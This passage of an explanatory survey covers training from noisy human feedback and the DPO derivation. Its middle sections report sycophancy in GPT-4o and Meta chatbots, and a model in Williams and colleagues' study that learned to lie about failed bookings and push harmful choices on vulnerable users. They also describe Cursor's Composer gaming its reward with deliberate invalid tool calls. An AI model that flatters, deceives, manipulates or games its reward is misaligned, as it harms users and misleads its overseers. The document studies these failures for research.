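In both maze games, agents trained with Voting beat agents trained on a detailed task reward that experts designed. Removing either the five-second windows or the "no preference" margin made Individual perform worse.

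With voting, each agent in the maze games benefits from 50 people's ten-minute sessions, or more than eight hours of scoring. This extra data only partly explains why voting helps, because the agents did worse in both maze games when Ji and Chen put everybody's pairs into a single reward model without voting. A simple majority vote, which ignores how close the result was, also did worse.

Voting cancels out errors that differ from person to person. It doesn't identify the better trainers. The top 15 of the 50 supplied about 30% of the winning votes, which matches their share of the group. If most of the trainers share a misconception, the vote will reproduce it. Voting also works poorly when people want different things. If 30 people like a fast robot and 20 like a gentle one, the minority's preference isn't noise, and a separate model for each group would serve them better.

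### Filtering out wrong marks

Another approach is to look for individual marks that are probably wrong. CANDERE-COACH adds a filter to Deep COACH. Before training starts, a small neural network called a classifier learns from a few dozen marks known to be correct, and predicts whether a trainer would call a given action good or bad. During training, the program repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of stored marks.
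2. Measure how much each mark surprises the classifier. If the classifier gave "good" a probability of 0.9, a "good" mark has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If it gave "good" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.
3. Keep the least surprising marks. If the trainer gets 30% wrong, keep 70% of the batch.
4. Flip some of the most surprising marks, turning "good" into "bad" or the reverse, and ignore the rest.
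5. Update both the policy and the classifier with the marks from steps 3 and 4.

The researchers tested the method in three simple simulated tasks, mainly with 30% or 40% of the marks flipped. At 30%, it learned all three, while plain Deep COACH was unstable or failed. At 40%, the method still did better than Deep COACH but no longer reliably landed a spacecraft, the hardest task. A version built on Deep TAMER showed a similar pattern in the one task where they tried it.

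In one test with 30% noise and no flipping, about 95% of the marks that passed the filter were correct. By the squared rule, the filtered set is worth 3.5 times as much as the original, even though the program discarded three marks in ten. The real gain is probably smaller, because the errors that pass the filter tend to match the classifier's own mistakes, so they no longer cancel out.

The method needs some correct marks to start with, between 25 and 40 in the pole-balancing task. It could handle errors in 10% or 20% of these starting marks, but did not do well with 30%. It also requires the error rate as an input and, like Advise with its single accuracy setting, assumes that the rate is the same for every action. In the tests, a program gave all the marks and flipped some at random, so the errors matched that assumption exactly.

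A human trainer might also raise her standards over time, whereas CANDERE-COACH assumes that each action in each situation has one correct mark. COACH's designers expected a good trainer to stop praising a mediocre action as the agent improved. Her first criticisms of that action would contradict the classifier's predictions, and the filter might discard them or flip them back to praise. The method suits a trainer who keeps one standard but makes careless mistakes.

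### Estimating which marks to distrust

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses good/bad marks, such as likes, on single chatbot answers, and lets the error rate vary from one item to the next. For example, almost everyone will notice that an assistant booked a meeting for 2 p.m. instead of 10 a.m., but people are much more likely to disagree about whether someone who is upset needs practical advice or sympathy.

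For each answer, CleanRM estimates two probabilities: μ, that a good answer gets a "bad" mark, and ν, that a bad answer gets a "good" one. If *r* is the mark, 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the corrected mark is

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. A "good" mark becomes 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17, and a "bad" mark becomes −0.3 / 0.6 = −0.5. A truly good answer gets "good" nine times in ten, so its corrected marks average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. A truly bad answer gets "good" three times in ten, so its corrected marks average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. Individual marks are still unreliable, but their average is correct. The reward model's loss uses the same kind of correction.

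The denominator is Rad and colleagues' J. When J is close to zero, the correction multiplies every mark, including the wrong ones, by a huge number. So the correction removes the bias but can't recover information missing from the marks.

It's impossible to tell from a single mark how likely it was to be wrong, so CleanRM also needs a small set of reliable marks, for instance from experts. These made up 5% of the data in the main tests. A network estimates μ and ν for each answer, and the program uses these estimates to correct the marks. It then matches the answers with corrected marks to those with reliable marks, preferring pairs that are similar in both meaning and mark, and adjusts the estimates until the two sets match as closely as possible.

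Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public collections of rated answers, flipping marks at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true marks that a reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the marks less accurately than always guessing the average would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
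|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy marks, no correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef, the best earlier method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

When CleanRM used a single error rate, it lost nearly half of its gain over uncorrected training on HelpSteer, and more than half on the other two collections. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot also did better on HarmBench, a safety test, with CleanRM (0.79) than with the uncorrected reward model (0.67).

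In a separate test with average error rates from 5% to 20%, Pan and colleagues found that extra reliable marks helped little at 5% but clearly helped at 15%. The errors were artificial, though, with another reward model setting the probability that each mark would be flipped. Such regular errors may be easier to learn than those of real users.

CleanRM can correct some systematic errors because it uses outside information. If users tend to like confident but false answers and the reliable set includes such answers with "bad" marks, the network can learn to discount users' approval of them. It can't do this if the experts were fooled too. Similar corrections also work when the judge is software. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats an AI model that decides whether an agent completed its task as a source of noisy good/bad marks.

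### Reading scores from brain signals

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Sensors on the scalp can detect it (electroencephalography, or EEG), so a person could in principle score a robot just by watching it, but the signal is hard to read. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used recordings from 12 people, and its classifiers recognised the signal with 70% to 90% accuracy for most of them.

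By the squared rule, if 30% of the scores are wrong, the agent needs about six times as many. That may be acceptable for a brain signal, which requires no effort and could supply a score at every step, whereas Deep TAMER's trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps. But the classifiers read two-second stretches of the recording. If successive stretches overlap, one misreading will affect many scores in a row, so 25 times as many scores will contain much less than 25 times as much information.

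Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, tested how much weight to give the signal. A simulated robot arm had to move an object past obstacles, with a task reward for success and a penalty for collisions. If the classifier put the probability that the observer had seen a mistake at *p*, the program added this amount to the task reward:

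α × (0.5 − p)

The arm's success rate depended on the weight α:

| Weight α | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

The researchers conclude that a moderate weight helps, but that a larger one amplifies the noise and makes the arm too cautious. The formula suggests another possible cause of the caution. Any movement that doesn't look like a mistake earns a small reward, so with a high enough weight the arm might collect more reward by hovering safely than by finishing the task, like the robots in Knox and Stone's positive circuits.

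These numbers are weak evidence for any particular weight, since the spread around each result is larger than the biggest difference between results. In the study with Lee, which used a similar task but a different formula, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. Success late in training reached 0.39, compared with zero for the task reward alone and 0.54 for a detailed reward the researchers designed by hand. The agent did better with some people's signals than with the hand-designed reward, but much worse with others'.

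Both studies used a public set of recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot, not either arm as it learned. In the study with Jang, the researchers don't explain how they matched these recordings to the simulated arm's movements, so it is unclear how much the signal could have reflected what the arm was doing. A convincing test would need people to watch the robot as it trained.

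### Checking the scores before using them

The simplest way to check a trainer's consistency is to show her some clips twice without telling her. If her good/bad marks agree at a rate of a, she needs to give 1 / (2a − 1) times as many marks as a perfectly consistent trainer. That is 1.25 times as many at 90% agreement, 1.7 at 80%, 2.5 at 70% and 5 at 60%. Measuring the rate takes a fair number of repeated clips. If the true rate is 80%, the measured rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points with 25 clips and 4 with 100.

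Clips should be repeated at different intervals. If a trainer gives the same score to 90% of clips repeated after five minutes but only 70% of those repeated after an hour, her standard is probably drifting, so comparing scores given close together is likely to help more than filtering out surprising ones. The clips should also include obvious failures to reveal trainers who press "good" every time, since their scores are perfectly consistent too.

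Statistics for each trainer show whether people differ in generosity or in judgement. All the trainers need to score some of the same clips, because otherwise a low average may only mean that someone watched a worse robot. If one trainer gives three clips 8, 9 and 6 and another gives them 4, 5 and 2, they differ only in generosity, and subtracting each person's average removes the difference. If the second trainer gives 5, 2 and 9 instead, no rescaling will reconcile the scores, and the designer has to choose between voting and separate models. Plotting each person's average over the session may also reveal drift or the point at which someone stopped paying attention.

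If the agent learns from a reward model, the designer should hold some scores back from the model's training and test how well it predicts them. If 14% of the scores are random mistakes, which is roughly what Yu and colleagues' agreement rate implies, a model that had learned the trainer's standard perfectly would match about 86% of them. A model that matches many more has probably learned the trainer's consistent mistakes along with her standard, or has already seen the same clips in training.

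None of these checks will reveal a systematic error that the reward model has learned from the trainer. To find one, the designer has to compare a random sample of the trainer's marks with a more accurate source and sort the results by type of behaviour. In the coffee example, a second camera on 100 carries would show that the trainer marked 90 of them correctly. Sorting the carries by speed would show that about ten were fast and that she marked nine of those wrongly.

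## When the scores reward the wrong thing: flattery, manipulation and reward hacking

Like the trainer who couldn't see the coffee spilling, chatbot users sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns approval, so the policy can learn to earn more by giving answers that people like but that aren't good for them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its measured reward through behaviour that its designers didn't want. The most familiar example in chatbots is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they need correcting.

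Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. They assume the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. Under ideal training, the probability of each answer *y* ends up proportional to

π_base(y) × e^(βr(y))

where π_base is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β is how hard training pushes for reward.

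Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her otherwise. If people prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward that is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by 1.5^β.

| β | Agreement if 60% of people prefer it | Agreement if 60% prefer the correction |
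|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

People in the middle column like agreement only a little more than correction, but hard training produces a model that nearly always agrees. The calculation assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. When rewards vary and β is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make the model mostly agree, even if corrections earn more on average. The formula also implies that training won't make a model endorse the false belief if it never did so at the start, because training only changes how often the model gives answers it already gives.

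Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question, which they rated with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-rated one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest.

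These reward models were trained on comparisons, but the formula also applies to rewards based on thumbs-up ratings. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question rates the answer, since she is likely to share the misconception in her own question. They haven't tested this, but nearly all the ratings a product collects from its users are for answers to the users' own questions.

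### How much people approve of flattery

Agreeing with a user is fine when the user is right, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before looking at which answer people preferred. They compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements; by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on answers; and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

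The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the common explanation that people simply reward flattery. But on false claims about morality or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users, so its large margin fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, though the collections differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even well-judged approval could mislead a reward model, which may learn that agreement is good in general if most users in the data are right.

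Ratings from a live product also show that users can approve of conversations that may go against their interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to find conversations where Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could distort a user's beliefs, take over her moral judgements or make personal decisions for her. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

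The classifier mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who press the thumbs buttons may not be typical users. But Sharma and colleagues also found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". If a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, it would have counted as a success despite any later regret.

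### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

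OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.4 points lower. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts it 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour it.

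The episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a general effect in tests of 14 models, where placing a profile of the user directly before their message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

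Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, which no formal test measured. The company released the update because of the favourable user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

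The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on them whether or not its answers are better.

In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In October 2026, the Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) described OpenAI as placing more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when there is good reason.

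### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives cleaner evidence. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the company's chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
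| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. So the versions trained on hearts tended to end conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions. When training put the most weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes answered gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

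Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million answers. By comparison, about 21,000 more answers per million contained the word "bye".

Hearts had looked like a sensible signal because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The reward model's average prediction also tracked the hearts that users actually gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95, but Meta hadn't trained those versions to earn hearts. Once the chatbot began saying goodbye to everyone, a goodbye no longer indicated that a satisfied user was leaving.

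A second Meta team reached a similar conclusion about thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained its main reward model on annotators' comparisons. It also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, but found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

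| Bias | What happens | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers score higher than useful questions |
| Praise at the end | Users give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery and farewells score well |
| Uneven ratios | The balance of good and bad ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation | The model recognises the use instead of judging the answer |
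| Confounding context | A user who is already happy tends to rate the next answer well | The model relies on the earlier mood instead of the last answer |

The first two biases directly favour the wrong answers, while the harm from the other two is less obvious. If a reward model gives every answer in a cheerful conversation the same high score, a program that compares several answers to the same message will find no difference between them. The policy then learns little from the scores, or learns to steer conversations towards topics or moods that score well.

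Version 12 of the character model shows that training too hard for a reward model's scores can make a model worse. On users' conversations, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed (+0.05% on Meta's measure of how widely people engaged), but those users engaged 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which made its answers look formulaic.

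Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning. They aim for a win rate of about 60% and keep it below 65%. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. The system writes several candidate answers to a message, picks the best and trains the model to imitate it. Predictions of thumbs-up and of whether a user will continue the conversation are used only to help rank these candidates. Nie and colleagues attribute the version 12 result to overfitting the reward model in general, so it doesn't by itself show that thumbs-up were at fault.

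Ranking reduces the pressure on a biased reward but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and the ranking always puts flattery first. The best of four answers will then be flattering 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). If the model imitates those winners perfectly, a second round raises the share to 97%. Meta's heart-trained chatbots also learned from the best of four answers over many rounds, and still picked up the goodbyes. The characters are better protected because the annotators' preferences remain the main signal and the team limits how far each version can go.

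### Learning which users to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from other language models simulating users. They created about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

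| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as to go on using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Any reply that didn't admit the booking had failed | To lie about it or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Whatever led to a risky choice she then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

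In each round, the researchers collected conversations, picked those with the best and worst feedback, and updated the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users did, while the rest gave sensible feedback. The background notes on the 2% suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

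Suppose 98% of users like honest answers and 2% like encouragement, and each user gives +1 to the kind she likes and −1 to the other. A model that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A model that tells the groups apart and gives each the answers it likes averages 1. The developer sees approval rise slightly, and a random check of 100 conversations would find only about two bad ones.

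This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings, but the booking assistant replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk people out of travelling, such as questioning whether they wanted to go in such bad weather.

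The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. It shows that a model will learn to single out such people if their messages identify them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Later work with real users supports parts of the argument. Han and colleagues watched a live chatbot learn to exploit a reaction, and Sharma and colleagues found that approval was above average for potentially harmful conversations. Neither study tested whether a model learns to single out vulnerable people, and Williams and colleagues point out that training a model to do this on real users could be unethical.

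### Composer's two shortcuts

Cursor's coding model, Composer, works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file. The training software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for discarded examples.

Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 30% chance of success. Attempting it has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, whereas a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures instead of discarding them. A broken call would then earn −1, so attempting the task would be the better choice.

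The second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

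Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, also gets a reward of zero when it makes no suggestion. This works well because the programmer just keeps typing. But if a user asks an agent to fix a bug and it does nothing, the user still has the bug, so the right reward for inaction depends on what the user loses by it.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, since it can exploit any flaw in how a company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are "less forgiving". Each attempt therefore works like a bug report that helps the company fix its reward.

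They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how important this condition is. Real users' ratings were part of the reward, but the people who should have reported the model's flattery as a bug liked it.

| Case | What looked good | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users' reactions in the A/B test | Hints from expert testers, then two days of general use |
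| Meta's hearts | Hearts from real users | Reading the answers, and a separate helpfulness score |
| CharacterFlywheel, version 12 | A reward model's ratings on users' conversations | Engagement in a live test, and ratings on internal conversations |
| Composer's questions | The training reward | The falling rate of edits |

Real users helped reveal the problem in the first and third cases. OpenAI recognised it within days of the full release, after its offline tests had missed it, and people's behaviour contradicted the reward model's rating of version 12. But in every row, the evidence of a problem came from something other than the measure that looked good. Even Cursor found Composer's needless questions by monitoring its edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints from users.

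The argument works best for code because programmers find out quickly when it doesn't run. Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may take a year to learn that the plan was bad, and she is unlikely to change her thumbs-up then. Code can also fail slowly, and an edit with a security flaw that nobody notices for months still counts as a success.

Measuring what people do over a longer period would catch some of these failures, depending on the measure. Nie and colleagues judged their models by engagement, which would also rise if lonely people became dependent on a character. A developer could instead ask a sample of users, weeks later, whether the advice had turned out well, and keep their answers out of training as an independent check.

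### Changing the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the agreeing answer's advantage, so agreement would stay at the original 20%, neither rising nor falling, however strong the training. They prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement with errors, a penalty of the right size gives the one closest to the policy ordinary training would produce.

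The proof assumes a program that can tell when a belief is false and when an answer endorses it. A real one would make mistakes, which the policy could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several answers.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for hearts only when it also scores well for helpfulness. A model would then no longer earn that reward for answering gibberish with "Bye! Take care", but it could still earn it for saying goodbye to someone who was leaving. They left this for future work.

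Correcting the reward may not be enough if the bias has another source. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations, so the team began cleaning up those messages as well.

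## Choosing between scores and direct preference optimisation: how much data each needs

Many developers avoid live scoring by collecting preference pairs once and training on them with DPO. It is hard to tell from published results whether this saves human effort, because experiments comparing the two approaches usually change several things at once.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO has the same goal as the standard chatbot recipe. The policy π should earn a high reward *r* without straying far from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*, the goal is to maximise

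average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gives the full derivation, which has three main steps.

1. The best possible policy is π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the goal turns it into a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π\*), which is highest when π equals π\*. Shapira and colleagues used the same formula for flattery, but their β measured the push for reward, so it is the inverse of this one.
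2. Solving that formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a preference from the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels. Without this step the method would be impractical, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

Putting the policy being trained in place of π\* gives the loss for one pair, in which y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one:

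L = −log σ( β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the logarithms of both probability ratios are zero. The predicted chance that people prefer the preferred answer is σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's probability to 0.4 and lowers the rejected one's to 0.15, the ratios become 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.5, the predicted chance rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41.

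The loss would also fall to 0.41 if the preferred answer dropped from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.0375, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. The preferred answer would be half as likely, and the lost probability would have gone to answers nobody had judged. Lambert describes this as a known problem with DPO whose practical effect is unclear. A live trainer would see some of those answers and could give them low scores.

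### Three differences in one comparison

Training on live scores can differ from DPO in the kind of judgement people give, how recent the behaviour they judge is, and whether a separate model predicts their judgements.

| Method | Judgement | Behaviour people judge | Separate model of their judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Scores | Fresh | Yes |
| COACH | Scores | Fresh | No |
| Standard chatbot recipe | Preference pairs | Stored, though the reward model rates fresh answers | Yes |
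| DPO | Preference pairs | Stored | No |

If TAMER learned a task from less data than DPO, any of the three differences could be the reason. A designer deciding whether to ask people for scores or comparisons needs an experiment that changes only the kind of judgement people give.

"Less data" also has several meanings:

- **Judgements** are the scores or choices that people give.
- **Human minutes** include the time spent watching or reading before each judgement.
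- **Rollouts** are cheap for a chatbot but expensive for a robot that can break.
- **Compute** covers both training and generating new behaviour.

A method that needs far fewer judgements may save little time. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to read an answer and 5 seconds to record a verdict. Eight scores take 8 × 35 = 280 seconds, and four comparisons take 4 × 65 = 260 seconds, since each comparison involves reading two answers. If four comparisons taught a model as much as eight scores, the number of judgements would fall by half, but the person would save only 20 seconds.

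### Eight scores or 28 pairs

Scores can also supply the pairs that DPO needs. If a person scores eight answers to one prompt, the answers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and the higher score in each pair shows which answer she prefers. Ranking the eight answers by comparing two at a time could take her 16 comparisons.

Eight scored answers to the same prompt give 28 preference pairs only if all eight scores differ. If the rater can only say "good" or "bad" and marks four answers each way, 16 pairs have a winner and 12 are tied. If she marks all eight "good", there are no usable pairs. The scores must also be comparable. If two people score four answers each and one is more generous, only the 12 pairs scored by the same person are safe to use, six from each.

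The 28 pairs derived from eight scores are less informative than 28 separate judgements, because they contain only the information in those scores. One careless score can affect seven of the pairs.

Converting scores into preferences works well when the scores come from a program. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that estimates the values of two actions it took in similar situations. It labels the one with the higher value as preferred and trains on the pair with a loss much like DPO's. On six simulated control tasks, it matched or beat SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All its values were on the same scale because they came from one estimator.

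Human scores are harder to turn into preference pairs. Pref-GUIDE had to restrict its comparisons to scores given within about five seconds of each other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that, in early experiments, reward models trained on pairs made from people's ratings did worse than those trained on direct comparisons. They suspect people think differently when rating answers one at a time.

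In one dataset, annotators first rated two answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale and then said which was better. In about 27% of cases the two answers had the same helpfulness rating, so the ratings could not be used to form a preference pair. But in 45.5% of those ties, the annotators consistently preferred one answer. Roughly one in eight of all the pairs therefore had a consistent preference that the helpfulness ratings did not show.

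### Ratings against comparisons

Because people rated and compared the same answers, Wang and colleagues could largely isolate the effect of using ratings or comparisons. They trained reward models on each type of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the comparisons, annotators had also said whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better. They then measured how often each model picked the right answer in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers.

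| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best models trained on ratings and on comparisons performed about equally well. Leaving out the strength of a preference, as ordinary DPO does, reduced performance more than switching from ratings to comparisons. Training on both types of judgement gave the best result of the four approaches, so an annotator who has already read two answers might as well both rate and compare them.

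The experiment doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons take less human time. Annotators always gave the ratings first, so they had already thought carefully about both answers when they compared them.

The published number of pairs also understates the work involved. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers dropped those on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. They kept 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs, which works out at four or more individual judgements per pair kept. Filtering raised agreement on the comparisons from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the helpfulness ratings was 0.79, so comparisons were more consistent than ratings only after the researchers had removed the difficult cases.

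People can also rate each robot behaviour on its own, without comparing it with another. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on ratings of individual rollouts. Their model treats the ratings as categories and learns to predict which one a person would choose. Treating ratings as ordinary numbers would make the step from "bad" to "fair" as large as the step from "good" to "excellent", which may not be what people mean.

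*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and driving. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were values for groups of similar situations and comparisons between two such groups. In each environment the researchers trained a reward model for each kind of feedback and then trained agents on its predictions.

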